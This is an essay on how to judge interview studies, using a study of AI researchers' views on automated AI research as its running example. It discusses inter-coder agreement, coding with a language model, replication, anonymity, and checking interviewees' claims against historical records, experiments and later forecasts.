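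A low kappa for a rare view can still be a useful warning. If two coders each find two people who reject recursive improvement, but have only one of them in common, they agree on 92% of the 25 transcripts and kappa is 0.46. Yet they agree on only one of the three people whom either coder counted as a dissenter. Authors should publish the whole two-by-two table, which takes up little space.

### Can a language model do the coding?

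For the figure about secrecy, Field and colleagues told Claude to find every relevant passage, copy quotations, and choose one of four codes: internal, public, uncertain or conditional, and no clear position. Claude read each transcript in a separate session, so one interview could not influence its reading of the next. The quotations made its codes easy to check, but the paper does not report how many of the codes a person checked or changed.

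Claude's instructions also included the type of organisation each participant worked for, and the figures then compare those types. A coder who expects lab employees to be confident may read an ambiguous remark as confident when a lab employee makes it. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found a related problem in interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the models' coding errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. Today's models are far better, but even a careful human coder can make this mistake. Field and colleagues could test whether the labels affected the codes by giving Claude the same transcripts with the organisations left out, and again with false ones, to see if the codes changed.

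The quality of the instructions makes a large difference. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, from 0 (no evidence of understanding) to 2 (explicit evidence). Two experts had already agreed on a score for every theme. The researchers refined their instructions on a few transcripts, then tested the first and final versions on 60 others using several prompting methods.

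| | First instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that matched the experts' | 63–69% | 76–81% |
| Kappa | 0.36–0.43 | 0.49–0.61 |
| Transcripts with all four scores matching | 25–28% | 33–47% |

Asking the model to reason in steps raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the refined instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the first ones. On average, the model did worse on longer transcripts. On one theme it matched the experts 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20, presumably because nearly all the teachers had the same score.

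GPT-4.1 came out in 2025 and is well behind current models. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports much higher agreement for six models that labelled 198 conversations between users and AI systems. Their kappas with one person's independent labels were 0.84 to 0.91 when they used a detailed codebook, and 0.68 to 0.81 when they used a set of rules written before the codebook. In a side experiment, three models read 40 transcripts without any list of codes and marked passages that covered 90 of the 97 a person had picked out. These were chats rather than interviews, and a researcher's hedged answer about the future may be harder to classify. Still, a strong model with a good codebook can probably code interviews about as consistently as a second person.

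Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person, because models can share a misreading. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of AI coders separately label texts ranging from court cases to open-ended interview answers, then debate the cases they disagreed on. Accuracy was higher where the debates were intense and unresolved, so two AI coders that quickly reach consensus may still be wrong. With only 25 transcripts, a person who has not seen the model's answers can code them all and compare the results.

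### Could anyone repeat the study?

A second coder can check only the analysis. To test the whole study, other researchers would have to conduct new interviews, and they would need to know how the first team did theirs. *Transparency and replicability in qualitative research* (Aguinis and Solarino, 2019) examined 52 articles in a leading management journal that relied on interviews with elite informants, and assessed whether each gave enough detail for any of three kinds of replication.

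| Kind of replication | People | Procedures | Example with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same population | Same | Recruit similar researchers in the same way, ask the same questions and use the same codes |
| Empirical | Different population | Same | Put the same questions to AI researchers in China |
| Conceptual | Same population | Different | Study similar researchers with a written survey |

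None of the 52 articles gave enough detail for an exact, empirical or conceptual replication. Aguinis and Solarino rated each article from 1 (not mentioned) to 4 (fully explained) on 12 criteria, which cover how the researchers designed the study, chose and interviewed people, and coded the answers, and whether they released the raw material. An exact replication needs information on all 12. An empirical replication mainly needs details of the procedures, and a conceptual one mainly needs details of the setting and the people. The average score for each kind of replication was 1.6 or 1.7.

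About a third of the articles (34%) fully explained what type of qualitative method the researchers used, and a quarter fully described the setting. Only 6% fully described the choice of interviewees, 6% the coding, and 4% the raw material. No article fully explained the researchers' relationship to the interviewees, how they decided that further interviews would add nothing new, or how they handled interviewees more powerful than themselves. Some of the missing detail may have been in earlier drafts, because reviewers and word limits often force authors to shorten their methods sections. An article can also leave out these details and still have correct findings.

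Political scientists leave out much of the same information. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel coded 145 articles published in 13 journals between 2000 and 2023. Field and colleagues are unusually open by comparison.

| | The 145 articles | Field and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 71% do not discuss it | Three routes, with the number of people from each |
| Number of interviewees | 26% do not give it | 25, of 182 invited |
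| List of interviewees | 82% have none | Role and type of employer for each person |
| Questions | 10% publish them | All 14 main questions |
| Appendix on the interviews | 30% have one | Questions, consent script and a sample prompt |

The political science articles that gave the number of interviewees had between 2 and 513. About half of the articles that explained recruitment used purposive sampling, mostly snowball sampling. Only a few gave response rates or reasons for refusals. But reporting is improving. Nearly all the articles that published their questions appeared in 2018 or later.

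### Is replication the right test?

Pratt, Kaplan and Whittington, in *The Tumult over Transparency*, replied to Aguinis and Solarino that replication doesn't suit the purpose of most qualitative research in management, which is to build theories that other methods then test. They add that organisations keep changing, so the same questions put to the same people a few years later would get different answers, and identical results would need explaining.

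Pratt and colleagues think that pursuing replication would make interviews worse. A good interviewer changes the questions as the study goes on and follows up on whatever the interviewee brings up, and would learn less by reading out a fixed list to make the study repeatable. They would instead judge a study by its trustworthiness, which means that readers can assess whether the researchers were honest about what they did and reasonable in their conclusions. They therefore think researchers should explain what they did, why, and with what effect.

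The point about change is convincing for AI. If somebody repeated Field's interviews today and got different answers, the most likely reason would be events since September 2025. A failed replication also wouldn't undermine a study that set out to explain how one researcher reasons about bottlenecks.

The argument is much less convincing when a study reports counts. "17 of 25" is a claim about transcripts, which do not change as the world does, so another coder can check it without interviewing anyone. If the two coders disagree, the number is less reliable than it looked. Aguinis and Solarino also have a fair answer to the charge that they applied the wrong standard. They classified 49 of the 52 articles as work that looks for regularities in an objective world, and researchers who claim to have found a regularity should expect others to look for it again.

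### Why anonymity is fragile

Publishing the transcripts would let anyone check the coding, but it could expose the speakers. Suppose a lab employs 2,000 researchers and a transcript reveals one researcher's topic, previous employer and year of joining. If each detail fits one researcher in ten, and the three are unrelated, only about two people fit all three. *Using Qualitative Data in EU Legal Research* describes influential political and legal figures as "especially vulnerable to breaches of anonymity" for similar reasons.

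AI has made it easier to identify people from what they say. Anthropic published the transcripts from its AI interviewer, including 125 interviews with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the scientists' transcripts mentioned a publication, and used widely available AI tools to link six of them to specific works. Some of these works were theses, which have a single author. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". More scientists may become identifiable as they publish the work they described. Prominent researchers are probably at greater risk, because more of their work and opinions are already public.

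Removing more detail protects people better but strips out context readers need, as Pratt and colleagues point out. Identifying details are also easy to miss. For example, an appendix to the paper by Field and colleagues names one doctoral student's university.

### What researchers can share

Much of what readers need to check an interview study is not confidential. Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) propose an interview methods appendix that explains how the researchers drew up their list of people to approach, how many agreed, how they recorded the interviews, and whether the last interviews still produced anything new. It includes a table with a row for each person they tried to reach, including those who refused or never replied. In an invented example about how Germany dealt with far-right parties, the researcher speaks to mainstream politicians, civil servants and campaigners, but the table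 shows that all four people approached on the far right and both constitutional judges declined or did not answer. Researchers can publish most of the table even if every interviewee wants to be anonymous, although for a small lab the rows may need to be vague.

Bleich and Pekkanen also recommend reporting each count both as a share of everyone interviewed and as a share of those who were asked about the subject or raised it themselves. Readers of Field's paper can work out only the first share for the five people who preferred transparency to fixed limits.

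Longer quotations help readers judge the coding. Shesterinina, Pollack and Arriola (2018), in *Qualitative Transparency Deliberations Final Report, Working Group II.2*, recommend extended excerpts and quotations in context. Tuncel describes a way to attach notes to a digital article so that readers can click on a claim and see its source material. If such a note included the question and the student's full answer, anyone could decide whether "nuanced" was the right label.

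Researchers can also deposit transcripts in an archive, with a delay before release or with access only for people who promise confidentiality. This is still rare. Of Tuncel's 145 articles, only two offered transcripts or recordings on request. Promises of confidentiality would not satisfy every lab employee, and a researcher who insisted on archiving might lose the most cautious interviewees or get blander answers from them.

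Many AI researchers agree to publication when asked. According to *Interviews*, 83 of Gates's 97 interviewees (86%) let the project share anonymised transcripts. Anyone can read what those 83 said about the argument that AI systems may not do what their designers intend, and check the count of how many accepted it. The 14 who refused may have differed from the rest, but they are too few to change most of the results by much.

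Field and colleagues told participants that their anonymised transcripts would be deleted at the end of the research unless they chose to make them public. The team should keep that promise, because it protects people who spoke on that understanding. But once the transcripts are deleted, nobody can find out which 17 people the abstract refers to. Before then, a second person could code all 25 transcripts under the same duty of confidentiality, and the team could publish a table showing how far the two coders agreed, without releasing any interview text.

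## What happens when interview claims are checked against records, measurements and later events?

Even if two people coded every transcript identically, the interviewees could still be wrong. Finding out requires comparing what they said with evidence from outside the interview, such as old letters, a timed experiment or later events.

### From what people say to what they do

Some sociologists doubt that interviews can show how people behave. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) define the "attitudinal fallacy" as inferring how people act in a situation from what they say about it. Their oldest example comes from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere asked the owners whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and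 only one said yes.

More recently, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' survey answers with how the employers treated real applications. The answers suggested that a black man with a criminal record had a 61.7% chance of a callback, but when such men applied, only 14.7% got one. LaPiere's owners behaved better than their answers suggested and these employers behaved worse, so researchers can't use a standard correction to infer behaviour from answers.

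People whose claims turn out to be wrong aren't necessarily lying. A study from the 1950s found that factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. Its author thought they had, largely without noticing, answered a different question about how often they pictured themselves going or how often they ought to go.

Jerolmack and Khan prefer observing people to interviewing them, but they don't want to abolish interviews. They accept that interviews can help to reconstruct past events and practices that nobody can observe, and that some answers predict behaviour well, as in studies of voting. They ask researchers either to show that similar answers have predicted behaviour before, or to say plainly that they are studying only what people say.

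Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that whether attitudes predict behaviour is too narrow a question. Interviews can show how people classify one another, what they imagine and what gives them a sense of worth, and an observer may never see any of this. An observer can also miss facts that shape what people do, such as a prison record or a family that would help in an emergency, and watching people act doesn't reveal why they do it. Another part of the reply, as Tavory (2020) summarises it in *Interviews and Inference*, is that talking is itself a kind of action.

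But Lamont and Swidler also point out that when people tell their life story from the present backwards, they make it more coherent than it was, and events seem to lead inevitably to where the person ended up. This weakness matters for interviews about discoveries.

Both arguments are right, but about different claims. Lamont and Swidler's defence covers a lab researcher's reasons for thinking that a company might keep a powerful model to itself. Jerolmack and Khan's warning applies fully if the researcher says the company *will* keep it, because the researcher is then predicting what executives will do in a situation they may never have faced.

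### The silence at Cold Spring Harbor

Barbara McClintock won the Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering that pieces of chromosome in maize can move from one place to another (transposition). That year Evelyn Fox Keller published a biography, *A Feeling for the Organism*, based chiefly on McClintock's scientific papers and on interviews with her and her contemporaries. In Keller's account, geneticists met McClintock's 1951 talk at Cold Spring Harbor with "stony silence". McClintock blamed her colleagues' attachment to old ideas.

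The historian Nathaniel Comfort began his research by asking people who had been in McClintock's audience. One was Norton Zinder, Lederberg's former student, who had attended as a graduate student. In 1996 Zinder insisted that everybody had taken transposition seriously but couldn't follow McClintock's larger theory, that the moving pieces controlled how a plant develops. In *When Your Sources Talk Back*, Comfort (2011) recalls wondering whether Zinder was just defending a mostly male audience against a charge of sexism, but Comfort was able to check the claim.

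Comfort reread the paper McClintock published from the meeting. Transposition came between a long introduction on broken chromosomes and a long discussion of gene regulation. Comfort then went through her annual reports, her letters, other scientists' letters about her, her research notes and further interviews. In one of those interviews, from 1980, she had told two other researchers that "the real point is control". Interviews had both raised the question and supported the answer, but Comfort could rely on them because papers from around 1951 agreed.

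Comfort's biography, *The Tangled Field*, came out in 2001. The table compares the standard story with his findings, which he had summarised in an article, *The Real Point is Control* (Comfort, 1999).

| Standard story | Comfort's finding |
|---|---|
| Geneticists didn't believe in transposition | Maize and bacterial geneticists accepted it at once, and maize geneticists confirmed it repeatedly in the early 1950s |
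| Transposition was the discovery she wanted them to accept | She cared about it as part of a theory of how genes control development |
| Molecular biologists rediscovered her work in the 1970s and proved her right | They found transposition in other organisms, but biologists had already discarded her theory of control |
| The Nobel Prize vindicated her | It rewarded transposition without the theory, and may have been bittersweet |

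According to a 2002 review of the book in American Scientist, McClintock was hardly an outsider before 1951. She had joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1944 and become president of the Genetics Society of America in 1945.

Documents can also exaggerate a scientist's influence. In 1967 McClintock won a medal from the National Academy of Sciences. Her closest colleague, Marcus Rhoades, chaired the award committee and asked another geneticist to review the press release. Comfort (2001), in *From controlling elements to transposons*, reports that this geneticist suggested adding that McClintock's ideas had probably influenced a famous French theory of gene regulation, but Comfort found that they had not. A historian who saw only the suggested wording might have taken it as independent support for McClintock's own view that her work was the forerunner of that theory.

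American Scientist describes Keller as linking the supposed rejection of transposition to sexism, but a review in The New York Review of Books praised her for seeing that the difficulties women face in science could not be the main explanation of McClintock's career. Comfort's evidence means the rejection can't be used as an example of sexism, but it doesn't show that McClintock faced no discrimination. Comfort also suggested that McClintock's love of freedom might reflect a fear of intimacy. American Scientist found this plausible but thinly supported, because McClintock had destroyed nearly all her personal letters. Historians were still discussing the contrast between Keller's visionary outsider and Comfort's McClintock in July 2026, when a conference on the history of science included the paper *Barbara McClintock (1902–1992)*.

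### Why McClintock left Missouri

Another part of the legend is that the University of Missouri denied McClintock tenure in the early 1940s. Newspapers reported this, though she never said it herself. Comfort suggested that she left for personal reasons. In *Missouri compromise*, Kass searched university and state archives for letters that scholars had believed lost, and found that the story was more complicated.

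In April 1941 McClintock asked her dean about her future, but he would not say whether she could expect promotion or whether the university would keep her if Lewis Stadler, the head of her research group, left. She wrote to Rhoades that she would have to find something else. Nobody had denied her tenure, and the university gave her a year's unpaid leave, reappointed her, and listed her courses for the year after.

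The records also supply facts missing from some of McClintock's recollections. She recalled that the university had excluded her from faculty meetings, which was apparently true, but as of 1939 its rules excluded every assistant professor. A historian with only the interviews might have taken the exclusion as evidence of discrimination against her in particular. Late in life she did not recall showing drafts of her papers to colleagues, but her letters and acknowledgements prove that she had.

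Yet Kass's documents support her on the larger point. In a 1941 letter, McClintock hoped that "the female element won't be a barrier" in her next job, as it had so often been before. Kass argues that people's memories absorb later beliefs. The women's movement may well have affected how others told McClintock's story, but the letter predates it.

Even documents from the time give conflicting reasons for her leaving. Stadler wrote that she was due for promotion that spring and that the trouble was her own unhappiness. According to notes by an official of the foundation that paid for the research, the dean said that she blamed Stadler's large pay rise for her not being promoted. The dean was not neutral, because a year earlier he had called her a "trouble maker" and hoped somebody else would hire her. Kass has not found the department's letter recommending promotion or any reply from the dean.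 Those could show whether the university would have promoted her, but not whether she would have stayed.

### Who invented PCR?

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, was developed at the Californian biotech firm Cetus in the 1980s. For *Making PCR* (1996), the anthropologist Paul Rabinow interviewed the people involved and heard conflicting accounts of who deserved the credit. The chemist Kary Mullis said the idea had come to him on a night drive in 1983, and he considered the invention his own. Some of his colleagues thought he'd had a clever idea but no convincing results, and they credited the team Cetus assigned to the project with making it work.

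Documents partly settle who did what in the development of PCR. The basic patent names Mullis as the only inventor, while a related patent on using the method to detect DNA sequences names him and five colleagues. The first paper to describe PCR in use appeared in December 1985 and listed Mullis fourth of seven authors. Of all these people, only Mullis won a share of the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for PCR. Laboratory notebooks can also show who ran which experiment and when.

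None of these records can show whether inventing a technique means having the idea or getting it to work. Patent law gives great weight to the idea, and the order of authors on a paper usually reflects who did the experiments, so each document favours one definition because of its purpose. Rabinow's interviewees could agree on every date and still disagree about who deserved credit. An interviewer who hears such a dispute should ask about acts that leave a record, such as first proposing the method in writing or getting the first result that colleagues accepted.

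### Twenty per cent faster, or nineteen per cent slower

People can also misjudge events that ended minutes ago. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

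Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (margin of error about 2% to 39% longer).

A programmer knows fairly well how long a task took, but never sees how long it would have taken without AI. If a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, someone who believes AI saved 20% must imagine the job would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The programmers had no obvious reason to mislead METR and their memories were fresh, but they misjudged the effect of using AI, and only the random assignment revealed the error.

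The slowdown finding is now out of date, because it concerned the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment later that year and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most may never have entered the experiment. Missing tasks can skew an experiment in the same way that researchers who decline interviews can skew an interview study.

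Interviews with lab staff contain many estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that he expected tools that would make him code three to five times as fast. By August 2026, according to Field, Anthropic was reporting that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. Anthropic added that this probably did not make them eight times as productive. Lines of code are easy to count, but the comparison still requires a guess at how many the engineers would have written without AI.

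Even if the eightfold figure for lines of code is right, productivity can rise much less. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 65% of the original time, so the engineer is only about 1.5 times as fast overall.

A non-profit researcher in Field's sample rightly suggested measuring the speed-up directly at the companies that use AI to do AI research. A lab could do this by randomly assigning some projects to a weaker model, asking staff afterwards how much time they thought they had saved or lost, and publishing their estimates alongside the measured speed-up. The comparison would also give readers of past interviews a rough idea of how far off such estimates tend to be.

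### Which milestones have since passed?

Field and colleagues asked what milestones would show that AI research was about to accelerate. In the August 2026 essay, Field writes that some of these have passed since the interviews, and gives three examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sakana released an "AI Scientist" that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system in which an AI agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats.

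At least two of the three examples can't test foresight. One interviewee was already citing AI's results in the "recent" Olympiad in his 2025 interview, and Sakana announced its first accepted workshop paper in March 2025, five months before the first interview. Karpathy's system is newer and resembles one milestone from the interviews, an AI training a seven-billion-parameter model almost unaided, but Field doesn't say how large Karpathy's models were.

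Most of the milestones were events that interviewees said would change their minds, not predictions. If one of those events happens, the natural next step is to ask the person who named it whether it changed their mind. A researcher at a large technology company said that if models got better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar fields, "then maybe I would agree" that an intelligence explosion was closer. A second interview could show whether people keep to such commitments or move the milestone.

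One lab researcher came close to giving a dated forecast. He used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. He assumed that the horizon would double every four months and guessed that 40 hours was about five doublings away, which points to spring 2027. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 40 hours in early 2027, slightly earlier than he forecast. METR now uses new and harder tasks, so its latest estimates may not be exactly comparable with the ones he used.

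This is a good forecast, but he made it by extending METR's published curve, as he said. Its success is evidence that the trend has continued, but very little evidence of what he knew from working in a frontier lab, because anyone with the chart could have made the same forecast.

The larger forecasts have not yet been settled. Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. A doctoral student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, or by September 2027 at the latest.

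### Did the labs keep their best models to themselves?

Ten interviewees expected companies to keep models that speed up AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six took positions in between. By December 2026, all of them could claim to have been right.

The public can buy coding models that meet the team's loose definition, as the four predicted. But according to employees who spoke to Axios, the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI were still internal in November 2026, roughly as the ten predicted. Together, these outcomes best match what the six predicted.

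The interviewees' reasons have held up less well than their prediction. Those who explained why labs might hold models back mostly mentioned an advantage over competitors (12 transcripts) or a shortage of computing power (10), but the employees who spoke to Axios were worried that nobody could control the models. Competition may still be part of the explanation, since a company has little reason to advertise that motive. But if a prediction comes true for a reason the speaker never gave, it isn't evidence that the speaker understands how labs make decisions.

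So far, the interviews have been misleading about the role of government. Seven transcripts contain the idea that governments would stop companies from keeping such models secret, and one lab researcher thought the FBI would raid the companies. Instead, the US restrictions of 2026 applied to models that companies wanted to release, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Other interviewees had worried about restrictions of this kind.

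### How a year of forecasts turned out

Predictions are easier to check when people write down numbers in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The first five rows of the table show scores on standard tests of AI models.

| | Around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
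| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
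| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the tests and 20 points too low on another. They did worst on revenue and public concern, where they had less good data to extrapolate from. Their starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many assumed revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

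Some forecasts failed because people misjudged the companies' motives. Many respondents forecast a low score on the cybersecurity test because they thought labs would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Readers who discount an interview because the speaker had a motive can make the same mistake, since a motive that sounds obvious may have had little effect.

Most of the forecasters were recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later, so the 2025 results don't help us decide which group is right about when the machines will arrive.

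The same applies to interviews. Even if Field's interviewees had forecast every test score correctly, that wouldn't show that automated research is dangerous, because people who disagree about the danger could have made the same forecasts. It also wouldn't make the sample representative. If 20 of 25 interviewees see a risk, later events can help show whether they are right, but not whether 80% of their colleagues agree with them.

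Luck also produces some impressive records. If 25 people answered four yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there would be an 80% chance that at least one got all four right. To judge a group by its forecasts, readers need the misses as well as the hits, so interviewers have to write down every prediction, with a date and a probability, before anyone knows the outcome.

### How to weigh what an interviewee says

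Historians and lawyers both tend to ask whether a witness was present, whether they had a motive to slant the story, how soon afterwards they spoke, and whether independent evidence agrees. The table applies these questions to four claims.

| Claim | Present? | Possible motive | When they spoke | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinder: geneticists accepted transposition in 1951 | Yes | Defending his colleagues | 45 years later | Papers and letters agree |
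| McClintock: the university excluded her from faculty meetings | Yes | Explaining why she left | About 40 years later | Agrees, but the rule covered all assistant professors |
| Programmers: AI made us about 20% faster | Yes | None obvious | At the end of the trial | Timings showed that they were slower |
| Lab researchers: companies will keep their best models internal | Not possible, since it was a prediction | Shares in the company, loyalty | Before the event | Partly agrees |

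The programmers look like the best witnesses on the first three questions, but they were wrong. Zinder was right, even though he had a possible motive and was describing something that had happened 45 years earlier. Four cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens, but they show why the last question should count most. The first three are mainly useful when no other evidence exists, or for deciding which claims to check first. Consistency is no substitute for checking, because people can repeat a story unchanged for fifteen years, as Atkinson and Sampson found, without anyone having checked it.

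How much it helps that the speaker was there also depends on the kind of claim. It helps a great deal with "the dean would not promise me a promotion" but very little with "the tool saved me time", because nobody can witness how long the work would have taken without the tool.

Checking a claim against several kinds of evidence is called triangulation, and it works only if the sources could be wrong independently of each other. Interviewees from one network often rely on the same information, so they can share the same errors. Four of Field's transcripts describe AI progress by the length of task a model can handle, but several interviewees cite METR's chart for it, so the evidence is still one chart. For years, writers who repeated the story of the stony silence were also mostly relying on one source, McClintock.

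A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the value of extra interviews. If *n* people each give an estimate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, ten interviewees are worth 2.7 independent ones, 25 are worth about 3, and a thousand are worth 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. But at any correlation well above zero, one person with a separate source of information adds more than another dozen from the same circle.

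Interviewers can identify the source of each important claim by asking "How do you know?" and recording whether the person saw it, read it or heard it from a colleague. If five people name the same colleague, the interviewer should talk to that colleague and count the five as one source.
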